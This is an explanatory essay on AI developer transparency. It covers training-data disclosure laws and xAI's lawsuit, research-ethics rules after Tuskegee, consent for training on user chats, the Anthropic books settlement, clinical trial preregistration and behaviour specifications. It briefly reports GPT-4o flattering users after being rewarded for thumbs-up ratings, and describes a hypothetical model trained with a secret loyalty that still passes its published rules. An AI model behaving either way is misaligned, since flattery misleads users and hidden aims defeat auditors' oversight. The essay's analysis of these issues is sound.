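OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted summaries of their training data for California. Sokhansanj described those from OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so". As of January 2026, the state had neither published guidance nor taken action against anyone, so developers were free to set the standard themselves. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early summaries broad and vague, and compares them to what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek calls "transparency theater".

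The Foundation Model Transparency Index, maintained by Stanford researchers, covers more than the two laws do. It scores large AI developers out of 100 on how much they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The fall partly reflects changes to the questions and the addition of new companies, so it does not prove that the same firms became more secretive. Orr notes that training data was among the most opaque areas, particularly how developers had acquired it. The index measures how much a company publishes, not whether it is true, so a high score is weak evidence of honesty.

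Developers have a good reason to be vague, because listing a pirated dataset gives copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Orr thinks that litigation has encouraged secrecy. A company that obtained its data properly has less to fear from being specific, so volunteering a specific summary would be a useful signal that it had done so. At present, even a careful developer can save itself trouble by being as vague as its vaguest competitor.

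Lawsuits have revealed more detail than the disclosure laws, because the other side can demand documents and challenge the answers, which readers of a summary on a company's website cannot do. The process is still imperfect. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports on a September 2026 hearing in a copyright case in which Meta had identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said the chance that Meta had used only nine seemed "rather fanciful".

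### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, that publishing trade secrets destroys its property without compensation, and that the law's wording is too vague. On 4 March 2026 the federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues.

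The free-speech argument depends largely on how strictly a court tests the law. American courts use roughly three standards:

- The mildest, called rational basis, lets a state require businesses to publish plain and uncontroversial facts if it has a reasonable purpose. California wants this one.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Judge Bernal applied this test.
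- Strict scrutiny requires a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and few laws survive. xAI wants this one.

xAI told the judge that it was far from clear whether the information had any value to consumers. He replied that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of it, according to passages that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reprinted. He also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. But he did not declare the law constitutional. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), which was not enough to suspend the law.

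xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In its brief it argued that "consumer curiosity" was the only interest California had put forward and that this could not justify the law, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reported. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and developers must still comply in the meantime.

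Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a broad free-speech win for xAI would threaten other disclosure laws for AI companies, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Even if the courts applied only intermediate scrutiny, companies would have a stronger basis for challenging such laws. A win only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to them. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at an advocacy group that supports California's training data law, expects the courts to lean towards the state.

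### Are the sources a trade secret?

xAI describes its datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public", in a complaint that Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quoted. It also argues that even a partial list could show competitors what to collect. That is plausible. Two developers with similar computers and methods may get different results because one found better data, and a selection of public sources can be a trade secret even when every item is available to anyone.

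Similar arguments have defeated disclosure laws before. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, which the state could then publish. The court held that the law took the companies' trade secrets without compensation, even though the industry had spent decades deceiving the public about its products.

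The trade secret claim is weaker against AB 2013, which requires much less than a recipe. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that general information is harder to protect as a secret because competitors can do less with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without apparent difficulty, and xAI has posted a summary too. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming as its own secret the personal data and copyrighted material that it took from others. The objection has moral force but is weaker legally, since xAI could own the secret of what it selected without owning the works themselves.

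California's position is still awkward, because it stresses how general the summaries are to defeat the trade-secret claim, but to defeat the free-speech claim it has to show that they are useful. Accepting vaguer summaries makes the law easier to defend against the first claim and harder to defend against the second.

A lookup service might serve users better than a longer list. A novelist who proved that she owned a book could ask whether it was in the training data and get a yes or no. Competitors would learn almost nothing from one answer, and requiring proof of ownership would stop them from reconstructing the dataset by asking about millions of works. Neither law requires such a service. It would cost money, copies without a title or author would be hard to match, and the novelist would still have to trust the company's answer unless somebody independent tested the system. But the answer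 would be a specific claim about her own book, and an employee or a court could expose it if it were a lie.

### The decisions behind a dataset

Orr thinks that even complete lists would leave out what matters most. A list of what is in a dataset doesn't explain why the developer included it or how anyone could object. Staff build datasets by trial and error, but summaries written afterwards make the process look orderly and hide the choices that people might contest. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, and the public doesn't know how these choose which pages to visit. Orr cites research in which such choices gave too much weight to older, well-linked, English-language sources from institutions. A model trained on that material could work less well for people those sources don't represent, even if the list of sources was accurate.

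Orr is right that the choices matter, but a company's reasons are harder to check than its sources. A developer that left out forum posts because filtering them was expensive could claim it did so to protect privacy. It is more useful to publish the rules for selecting data than the reasons behind them. If a developer published its filter instructions or its quota for each language, an inspector could compare them with the data, and speakers of a neglected language could complain about the quota without guessing at anyone's motives.

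This matters even more for training choices. AB 2013 covers the data that developers use to adjust a model's behaviour as well as the text it first learns from. OpenAI's summary mentions data from users and human trainers, but does not explain what their judgements rewarded. OpenAI began to reward GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter them. "Information from users" would have accurately described the data both before and after that change in rewards.

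## Consent and ethics review for people's data

Knowing that a company trains on users' information helps the man with epilepsy only if he can refuse. Medical researchers have had to follow rules about refusal for half a century, largely because of the Tuskegee study. In most cases they must ask people before studying them, and a committee must approve the study, including how they ask, before it starts.

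### What Congress did after Tuskegee

Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee, exposed the syphilis study through the Associated Press in 1972. Congress held hearings and then passed the National Research Act, by 72 votes to 14 in the Senate and 311 to 10 in the House. President Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974. According to The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50*, an essay by the lawyers Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf, the Act had three main elements. It created a commission to write ethical principles, required institutions applying for research grants to have review boards, and told the health department to issue regulations. In a comment on the essay, the legal scholar Alexander Capron points out that the Act covered only research that the department funded or conducted. Other federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule, in 1991.

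The commission published its principles in 1979 as *The Belmont Report*, named after the conference centre where its members had met. It set out three principles and derived a practical requirement from each:

- **Respect for persons:** people should decide for themselves, and those who can't need protection. Researchers must therefore get informed consent.
- **Beneficence:** researchers should avoid harm and do as much good as they can, so somebody must weigh the risks of a study against its benefits.
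- **Justice:** the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly, so researchers must not pick subjects because they are poor or easy to manipulate.

The Tuskegee syphilis study violated all three principles of the Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The report mentions the study under justice because the doctors had used disadvantaged Black men to study a disease that can affect anyone.

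The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It doubted that researchers need only tell people what doctors customarily tell patients. A volunteer takes risks that her own care doesn't require, so she may want to know more than a patient would. Rothstein and Wolf report a common criticism that the commission did not rank its three ethical principles or explain what to do when they conflict.

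### What a review board checks and can stop

Each institutional review board has at least five members, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). At least one must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not take part in reviewing it. The board must satisfy itself on several points:

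- The researchers have kept the risks as low as a sound design allows, and the likely benefits justify the risks that remain.
- They have chosen their subjects fairly.
- They will obtain consent and record it, unless the rules allow an exception.
- Where necessary, they will monitor the results for safety and protect people's privacy.

A consent form must open with the facts most likely to affect someone's decision to take part. It must explain the study's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and any alternative treatment, and state that people may refuse or leave at any time without penalty. It can't ask them to give up their legal rights.

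The ethics review board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. The institution's managers may block a study that the board approved, but they may not approve one that it rejected. The board can also have someone observe researchers obtaining consent, and it can suspend or end a study that breaks the agreed terms or causes unexpected serious harm.

These rules would have required the Tuskegee doctors to tell the men that a spinal tap was not a treatment and, from the 1940s, that penicillin was available. Few men would have stayed in the study if they had known this. But a review board mostly sees what researchers submit. Doctors willing to lie to their patients might also have lied on the application, and only an observer or an informant would have caught them.

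Rothstein and Wolf mainly object that review boards have reasons to favour the institutions they oversee. The United States had about 2,300 boards in 2023, most of them attached to universities or health care institutions, which earn money and prestige from the studies under review. Most independent boards are commercial and may lose customers if they reject too many studies. Federal officials inspect only a small fraction of boards each year, and there are no clear criteria for a good review, so it is hard to know how often boards approve studies they should have stopped.

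The other gaps in the rules matter more for AI:

- Federal law makes the Common Rule binding only on research that the government funds or conducts. Many universities apply it to all their research by choice, and Maryland and Virginia require it for all research, with little enforcement. Trials of new drugs come under similar rules from the Food and Drug Administration, but most other commercial research does not.
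- The rule does not protect information if the researcher can't readily tell whom it concerns, even if someone with better software could.
- A board may not consider the long-range effects of applying what a study finds. Rothstein and Wolf cite a comparison of 22 countries in which only the United States had such a ban.

### Whether patients became willing again

If Tuskegee made Black Americans unwilling to join medical research and the new rules reassured them, their willingness should have recovered. In *Are Racial and Ethnic Minorities Less Willing to Participate in Health Research?*, Wendler, Kington and colleagues (2005) searched for every published health study that reported consent rates by race. They found 20, covering more than 70,000 people, mostly in the United States.

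| Type of study | Black people who agreed | White people who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Three national health surveys | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Ten trials of treatments | 45.3% | 41.8% |
| Seven trials of surgery | 65.8% (all minorities together) | 47.8% |

All of these differences could be due to chance. The gap in invitations was larger. One heart surgery trial invited 2,065 white patients and 30 patients from all minority groups combined, and another invited 3,832 white patients and 16 minority patients. Wendler and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on minority patients' access to trials instead of trying to change their attitudes.

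Matthew Wynia and Vanessa Northington Gamble objected that a large body of research shows mistrust of health care among African Americans. In *Authors' Reply*, Wendler and Emanuel (2006) answered that they had measured what people did when asked to take part and had made no claim about trust. That is a fair defence, but it means the figures largely omit people who avoid doctors out of mistrust, since they are rarely invited to take part. The results are therefore compatible with Alsan and Wanamaker's claim that older Black men stayed away from doctors after 1972.

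Later surveys have produced conflicting results. Williams, Senft Everson and colleagues (2021), in *Demographic and Health Behavior Factors Associated With Clinical Trial Invitation and Participation*, surveyed 3,689 American adults and found that Black respondents were more likely than others to have been invited to a trial and less likely to have taken part. Only 9% of the sample had been invited, so the second finding rests on roughly 330 people. In *Disparities in awareness of and willingness to participate in cancer clinical trials*, a survey of about 140 cancer survivors, 69% of white survivors were willing to join a trial, compared with fewer than a third of Black survivors. *Racial Climate on Willingness to Participate in Clinical Research* reports a smaller gap for studies that involve taking medicine (58% of Black and 65% of white participants were willing) and a slight rise in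 overall willingness from 2011 to 2021. The results in *Promoting Diversity through an Understanding of Barriers and Drivers* are more hopeful. The share of Black respondents who were "very willing" to join a trial rose from 45% in 2015 to 59% in 2023, while the white share rose from 40% to 50%.

Willingness seems to have grown in the past decade, but none of these studies goes back to 1974, so they can't show what the review boards contributed. People's beliefs about researchers also remain grim. The Los Angeles Times' *A majority of Black Americans believe U.S. institutions are conspiring against them* (2024) reported that 55% of the 4,736 Black adults in a Pew survey agreed that medical researchers experiment on Black people without their knowledge or consent. According to the news site Capital B, more than 60% of Black adults in an earlier Pew survey thought serious misconduct was as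 likely today as in the past. BET's *Pew Survey Finds Black People Mostly Trusting Of Medical Science* reported that 78% in that earlier survey had at least a fair amount of confidence that medical scientists act in the public interest. Capital B adds that confidence now differs little by race, partly because white adults' confidence fell sharply after 2020, so the smaller gap doesn't show that trust has been repaired.

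### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Consent can fail even when the purpose is good and nobody intends to deceive. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that runs a London hospital, agreed to let Google's AI company DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* notes that the records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years. DeepMind needed the records for safety tests of Streams, an app it was developing to warn doctors of acute kidney injury.

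In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital had broken the Data Protection Act. The hospital had not adequately informed patients about the use of their records. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports at least four breaches.

A patient treated for a broken wrist would expect her doctors to read her records, but she would hardly expect a Google company to use them to test an app for kidney failure. The Belmont commission distinguished treatment, which aims to help a particular patient, from research, which aims at general knowledge, and advised that any activity with an element of research be reviewed. The test used the records of 1.6 million people, most of whom probably never had a kidney injury, so it looks more like research than treatment, even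 though the finished app would help with treatment.

The regulator did not fine the hospital. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) argues that it could hardly have done so, because the law allowed fines only for breaches likely to cause substantial damage or distress. Instead, the regulator asked the hospital to sign an undertaking with specific terms that could be checked. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Royal Free* (2017), the hospital had to find a proper legal basis for the project, explain how it would keep patients' information confidential in future trials, assess the privacy risks, and commission an audit that the regulator could publish.

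All of them applied to the hospital. DeepMind, which had its own panel of outside reviewers, received the records but was not held responsible for the missing consent. AI developers that license data from publishers, apps or hospitals could be in the same position, with the supplier responsible for asking people's consent.

### care.data and the national opt-out

England's care.data scheme was much larger. From 2013, NHS England planned to extract information from family doctors' records and join it to hospital records in a single database. Patients were included unless they objected. The NHS paused the scheme in 2014 after heavy criticism from bodies including the British Medical Association, the doctors' union. In 2016, the UK regulator found that the NHS's central data body had not acted on objections from hundreds of thousands of patients who did not want it to share their records for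 purposes beyond their own care.

NHS England closed its care.data patient database on 6 July 2016, the day the government published two independent reviews of data security and consent. SC Magazine's *NHS England single patient database scrapped* reported that one of the reviewers, Fiona Caldicott, concluded that "the public does trust the NHS with confidential data". People could trust their doctors with their records and still object to the database. MDDUS's *care data scrapped after review of security standards* (2016) reported that the minister, George Freeman, promised that the work would continue under the National Information Board "in order to retain public confidence".

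The main replacement was a national opt-out, which began in 2018. The government's response to the reviews, the Department of Health's *Your data security, better choice, better care*, accepted that people should be able to refuse uses of their information beyond their direct care. Patients only have to refuse once, and NHS organisations must apply the refusal, with some exceptions.

The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared* (2016) criticised one proposed successor as "basically, care.data without the opt-outs". It also argued that informing people and giving them a few limited ways to refuse did not meet the new European data protection law, which defines consent as a "clear affirmative action". Staying silent does not meet that definition. An opt-out may still be justified, for instance because large gaps in a medical database could mislead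 researchers, but the justification is the public benefit rather than the patient's consent.

### Whether these rules could cover AI training

Most training of commercial models falls outside the Common Rule because developers pay for it themselves. If Congress extended the rule to them unchanged, little would change. A man's conversation with a chatbot about his epilepsy probably counts as private information, since he shared it for a particular purpose and expects it to stay private. But the rule exempts researchers who record such information without identifying anyone and don't try to work out who the people are. A developer could remove names and claim this exemption, even though the man's town, employer and rare diagnosis might still identify him. The rule also exempts publicly available information. Where the rule did apply, an ethics review board could not consider how the finished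 model might affect other people, because the rule excludes long-range effects from its review.

The review procedure would be more useful than these exact rules. A board with outside members could review how a developer asks for data, along with some training choices, and could stop a collection that breaks the agreed terms. Before OpenAI offered its flattering GPT-4o update to a small group of trial users, a board would have asked what risks they faced, and a member might have mentioned users with delusions. A company's own board would have the conflicts of interest that Rothstein and Wolf describe, probably in a stronger form, because its members would be delaying a product.

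At present, people's power to refuse depends on the type of material:

| Material | Default | Who can refuse | Once a model has learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations on consumer accounts | Usually in | The user, with a setting | The developer can omit it from later models |
| Public web pages | In | Mostly the website's owner, by blocking crawlers | The same, but copies on other sites may remain |
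| Books | In, if the developer buys a copy | Nobody, under one court's ruling | The developer can delete the files, but the model keeps what it learned |

### Users' conversations

Until 2025 Anthropic trained on consumers' conversations only if they switched on a setting. On 28 August 2025 it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would train on new and resumed chats unless users refused. The change covered the free, Pro and Max plans, but not business, government or education customers. Anthropic would keep the data for five years if a user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. Existing users had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to make a choice before they could keep using Claude.

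Users could already choose whether Anthropic trained on their Claude chats, and the company changed the default to "on", as Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic presented the change as "giving users the choice". ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* reports that the pop-up for existing users had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch already set to "On". Someone who clicked the button without reading had agreed to the training.

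The default setting can affect how many people share their data more than their opinions do. Suppose that 70 of every 100 users never change their privacy settings, and that the other 30 split evenly for and against letting a developer train on their chats. If the setting starts off, 15 users contribute their chats. If it starts on, 85 do. Users' views are the same in both cases, so a high participation rate when the setting starts on is not evidence that they meaningfully agreed.

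By the Belmont Report's three elements of consent, the change does fairly well on voluntariness, since users could refuse and keep using Claude without penalty. It does less well on comprehension because of the button. A switch with no default setting would fix most of that problem but yield less data.

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI, like Anthropic, trained on consumers' chats unless the user changed a setting, while Meta gave most Americans no general way to keep chats with its assistant out of training. The large developers mostly excluded business accounts by default. A large corporate customer can also negotiate terms, while a person with one account cannot, which raises a concern under the principle of justice. There is no equivalent of the NHS's national opt-out, so someone who uses several chatbots has to find the setting in each one.

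Refusing consent after training has limited effect. Anthropic says it will not use deleted conversations for future training, but ICAI notes that a change of setting affects only future chats and that users cannot withdraw data already used. A model trains on millions of texts, each of which slightly changes a great many parameters, so it contains no separate record of a conversation to delete. Researchers have methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. A developer can be sure only by retraining the model without the conversation, which it is unlikely to do for one person. It can leave the conversation out of its next model, so a refusal takes effect gradually as the company retires old models.

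Turning off a data-sharing setting can't undo training that has already happened, just as withdrawing from a medical study can't take a patient out of a published average. The Common Rule has researchers explain the consequences of withdrawing, where appropriate, before people agree to take part. AI developers could similarly add a sentence beside the setting that explains this limit.

A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people they mention. A woman who asks a chatbot how to help her brother with his drinking may agree to let the developer train on the conversation, but her brother has not agreed.

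### Public web pages

Developers don't ask permission from the people whose writing they scrape. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish the names of their crawlers or similar labels, which a website's owner can list in a robots.txt file to mark what crawlers should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary in most places, though European copyright law gives more force to machine-readable refusals.

A website's owner controls its robots.txt file, so the file protects a newspaper better than it protects people who post on a forum. A man who described his divorce on a forum in 2009 can't edit the forum's file and may not remember the post. Even if the forum's owner blocks crawlers now, developers that collected the page earlier still have it, and other sites may have copies.

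The Common Rule exempts public information on the old and reasonable idea that anyone may read what is already public. That idea fits less well when developers collect everything to train a model. When a man posted online about his troubles in 2009, his post was technically public, but he wrote it for a few dozen people with similar troubles. Developers can't ask every such author for consent, because there are billions of posts and many are anonymous. In practice, they can filter out personal details before training and let people request the removal of pages that name them, but outsiders can't inspect the filter.

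### Copied books

Authors have obtained much more than forum users because copyright law gave them grounds to sue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought but may not use pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic, which had downloaded huge numbers of books from two pirate libraries, settled for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

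The Bartz v. Anthropic settlement covers 482,460 books. Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of them, or 91%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites some estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people claim in a typical class action. Personal notice probably raised the claim rate. The administrator wrote to nearly 595,000 people and firms and reached owners of 99.5% of the listed books, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). After fees and costs, about $3,127 remains for each claimed book. By default, an author whose publishing contract is still in force splits it equally with the publisher. According to the settlement site, the first payments, of about 70% of each award, were expected in the week of 23 November 2026.

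The site also lets a novelist look up her book. A match means that Anthropic downloaded a pirated copy. A blank result is less conclusive, because the list leaves out books without a timely copyright registration and books that failed other conditions.

Even a match doesn't show that a model learned from her book. Anthropic has stated that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of any language model it released commercially. Press reports often describe the case differently. For example, the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used pirated copies to train Claude. Anthropic's statement deserves more weight than a blog post would, because lying to a court in a case this size would be very risky. But the settlement does not provide for anyone outside the company to search the training data.

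Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and the copies it made from them. That removes the books completely if its statement is true. Otherwise, its models would keep whatever they learned from the books, because the order covers only the files.

In the settlement, authors gave up only their claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic does later. About 100 authors and publishers left the settlement and filed their own lawsuits. The settlement pays copyright owners for past copying but gives them no right to refuse future use of their work. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could buy a copy of a novelist's next book and train on it without asking her, although another court may disagree.

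## Declaring aims and tests in advance

For decades, drug companies could measure a medicine's effects in many ways, publish the flattering results and leave out the rest. Medicine responded by requiring researchers to state publicly, before a trial starts, what they will measure. Some AI developers now publish similar statements about how their models should behave.

### Study 329

In the 1990s SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil and Seroxat) in Study 329, a trial of 275 depressed adolescents. A 2001 article in a leading child psychiatry journal presented the drug as safe and effective for such patients.

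Jon Jureidini, Leemon McHenry and Peter Mansfield later compared that article with company documents disclosed through a lawsuit. The trial's protocol, its written plan, named two primary outcomes for judging the drug and six secondary ones. Paroxetine did not beat the placebo significantly on any of the eight. The company then tested at least 19 more measures and found a significant benefit on four of the 27. The article relied on those four.

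A reader who sees only four successes can't judge them, because a useless drug will probably succeed on some measure if researchers test enough of them. Under the usual statistical standard, such a drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one measure. With 27 unrelated measures, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%. Measures of depression overlap, so false successes tend to come in groups, and four of them are weaker evidence than they seem.

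According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a medical communications firm produced every draft of the article for SmithKline Beecham, and the firm's writer was acknowledged in the fine print for "editorial assistance". SmithKline Beecham sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine for uses that regulators had not approved.

New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline for consumer fraud in 2004. Years later, independent researchers obtained the original case forms for 34% of the participants in Study 329, the company's trial of paroxetine. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* reports that they found some side effects filed under mild labels, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidality, and concluded that the trial showed neither efficacy nor safety. GlaxoSmithKline also had to post the results of all its trials online. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine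 and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could therefore analyse the company's unpublished paroxetine trials along with the published ones.

### What a trial must declare

The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers had a strong reason to use it until 2005. That year the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the most prestigious medical journals, stopped accepting trials that had not been registered before the first patient enrolled. Congress followed with legislation in 2007, as *Transparency in ovarian cancer clinical trial results* recounts. Under the US rules, sponsors of covered trials must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, according to *Registration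 and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

A trial registry entry gives the trial's purpose, design, locations, rules on who can take part, and primary and secondary outcomes. The outcomes have to be specific, such as "change in score on the Hamilton depression scale after eight weeks", because "improvement in depression" would let a company choose among dozens of measures afterwards.

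A reader can check a published trial in four steps:

1. Find the registration number, which journals usually print with the abstract.
2. Open the register's history of changes and pick the version that was current when the first patient enrolled.
3. Compare its primary outcome with the one in the article, including the scale and the date of measurement.
4. If they differ, see when the researchers made the change. One made before anybody saw the results may have a good reason behind it. One made afterwards, or left out of the article, suggests that they switched to a result they liked better.

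If the company had registered Study 329, any doctor could have seen that the article's four successes were missing from the original eight outcomes.

Somebody still has to compare a trial's reported outcomes with the ones it declared in advance, and journals often don't. Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 new trials in five leading journals. They found that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction letter, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

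A declared plan can expose a problem many years later. STAR*D, a large American study of what to try when a first antidepressant fails, originally reported that about 67% of patients recovered after up to four treatments. In 2023, researchers who followed the study's own protocol put the figure at 35%. *Restoring STAR*D* (Xu, Kim and colleagues, 2025) continued that work on the patients who took a second drug along with the first.

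### Whether registration changed the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

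The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to make one of those the main result, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. Seven of the 30 articles from before 2000 named no primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out some other explanations. Placebos were about equally common in both periods, so the later trials did not set a harder test by comparing new drugs with effective old ones more often. Industry money is also an unlikely cause, since it would have pushed results in the favourable direction.

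They were right not to claim that registration caused the change. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the figures. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute also took a direct part in running nearly 80% of the later trials. The sample was also small, at 55 trials.

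Their list of trials raises two further doubts. First, ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures, such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later trials counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks, which are harder to prevent. This can't fully explain the drop in successes, because among trials that counted such events, successes still fell from about 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. Second, 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the register opened, so their researchers can't have registered before starting. Registering midway could still have stopped them from switching outcomes once the results were in, but this is weaker than the safeguard that journals now require.

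A low success rate may be normal for rigorous tests. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examined 120 very large trials across medicine and found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 33 of them, or 28%. Registration probably explains part of the fall in heart trials' success rate, but nobody knows how much.

### Results that arrive late or never

Declaring a trial is only useful if the sponsor then reports the results. In a 2020 paper, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that had to post results under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and at any time for 64%. Companies did better than universities, perhaps because they employ staff to post results. The on-time share had stopped rising by mid-2018. DeVito and colleagues blamed the regulators, who could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not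 done so.

An older study, *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*, found a lower rate, with online results for 73 of 243 trials (30%), though many of those trials fell outside the law. In 2025, even after a rule had made fines possible, *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* still described researchers who post results late or withhold them indefinitely. Most of the more than 500,000 studies listed on ClinicalTrials.gov by July 2024, including early drug trials and studies of behavioural therapy, are not legally required to report results, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

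It is unclear whether registering trials in advance made patients trust drug research more. Wingen and colleagues found that a short text about psychologists registering their plans and sharing their data did not measurably restore trust in psychology. Few patients have ever looked up a trial, so registration can increase their trust only through the doctors, journalists and researchers who do look them up.

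### Behaviour specifications

The behaviour specification is the closest thing AI developers have to a trial protocol. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Developers in several countries have begun to publish similar documents, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

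A developer that has published how its models should behave cannot easily excuse a failure as intended. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI could hardly present the flattery as a design choice, because its own Model Spec ruled it out. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), one purpose of the Model Spec is to help people tell a bug from a feature.

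The Model Spec centres on a "chain of command" for resolving conflicting instructions. Some rules are fixed, such as refusing to help make a bomb. Others are defaults that users, or the businesses building on the model, can change. For example, a user can get an insulting joke about himself if he asks for one. The document also includes sample answers that follow or break a rule. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced an October 2026 rewrite that organised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

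*Claude's Constitution* relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, uses it in training and calls it the final authority on what the company wants Claude to be. It covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. Anthropic also promises to report, for instance in system cards, where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions.

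A fixed rule is easier to check than a description of good character. Any reader can tell when a model has given bomb-making instructions, but sensible people might disagree over whether an answer showed wisdom. This makes rules better for declaring aims in advance, though not necessarily for training a model, since rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw.

Neither document is a full account of training. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", and leaves out its training methods and some finer internal distinctions of policy. This matters most for promises that outsiders can't test by talking to the model. OpenAI promises, for example, not to train its models to raise revenue or keep people chatting when doing so doesn't benefit them. If a chatbot always ends with another question, a user can't tell whether the company broke that promise or the model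 learned the habit from human conversation.

A developer with a hidden aim would leave it out of the specification. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan gives the example of a secret loyalty, where a model is trained to favour some person or group. A model could have a secret loyalty and still follow every published rule, and auditors would have to find it.

### How the documents change

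Unlike a clinical trial's plan, which should stay fixed, a behaviour specification keeps changing, and OpenAI usually writes its own to be up to three months ahead of what its models do. OpenAI says a model might not match the specification because training may lag behind the latest version, may teach something unintended and can't cover every situation, and because the model may apply a lesson wrongly in new situations. These reasons are plausible, but they mean that a company caught breaking its own rules nearly always has an innocent explanation. A single departure is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, while one that persists through several new models is stronger evidence.

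OpenAI keeps a public repository of every version of its Model Spec since February 2025, but not the first version, from 2024. It does not announce every change in a blog post. Its summary of the August 2026 update, in *Model Release Notes*, listed the main changes and mentioned "a few other small changes and copy edits". Readers have to compare the two versions to find out what those were.

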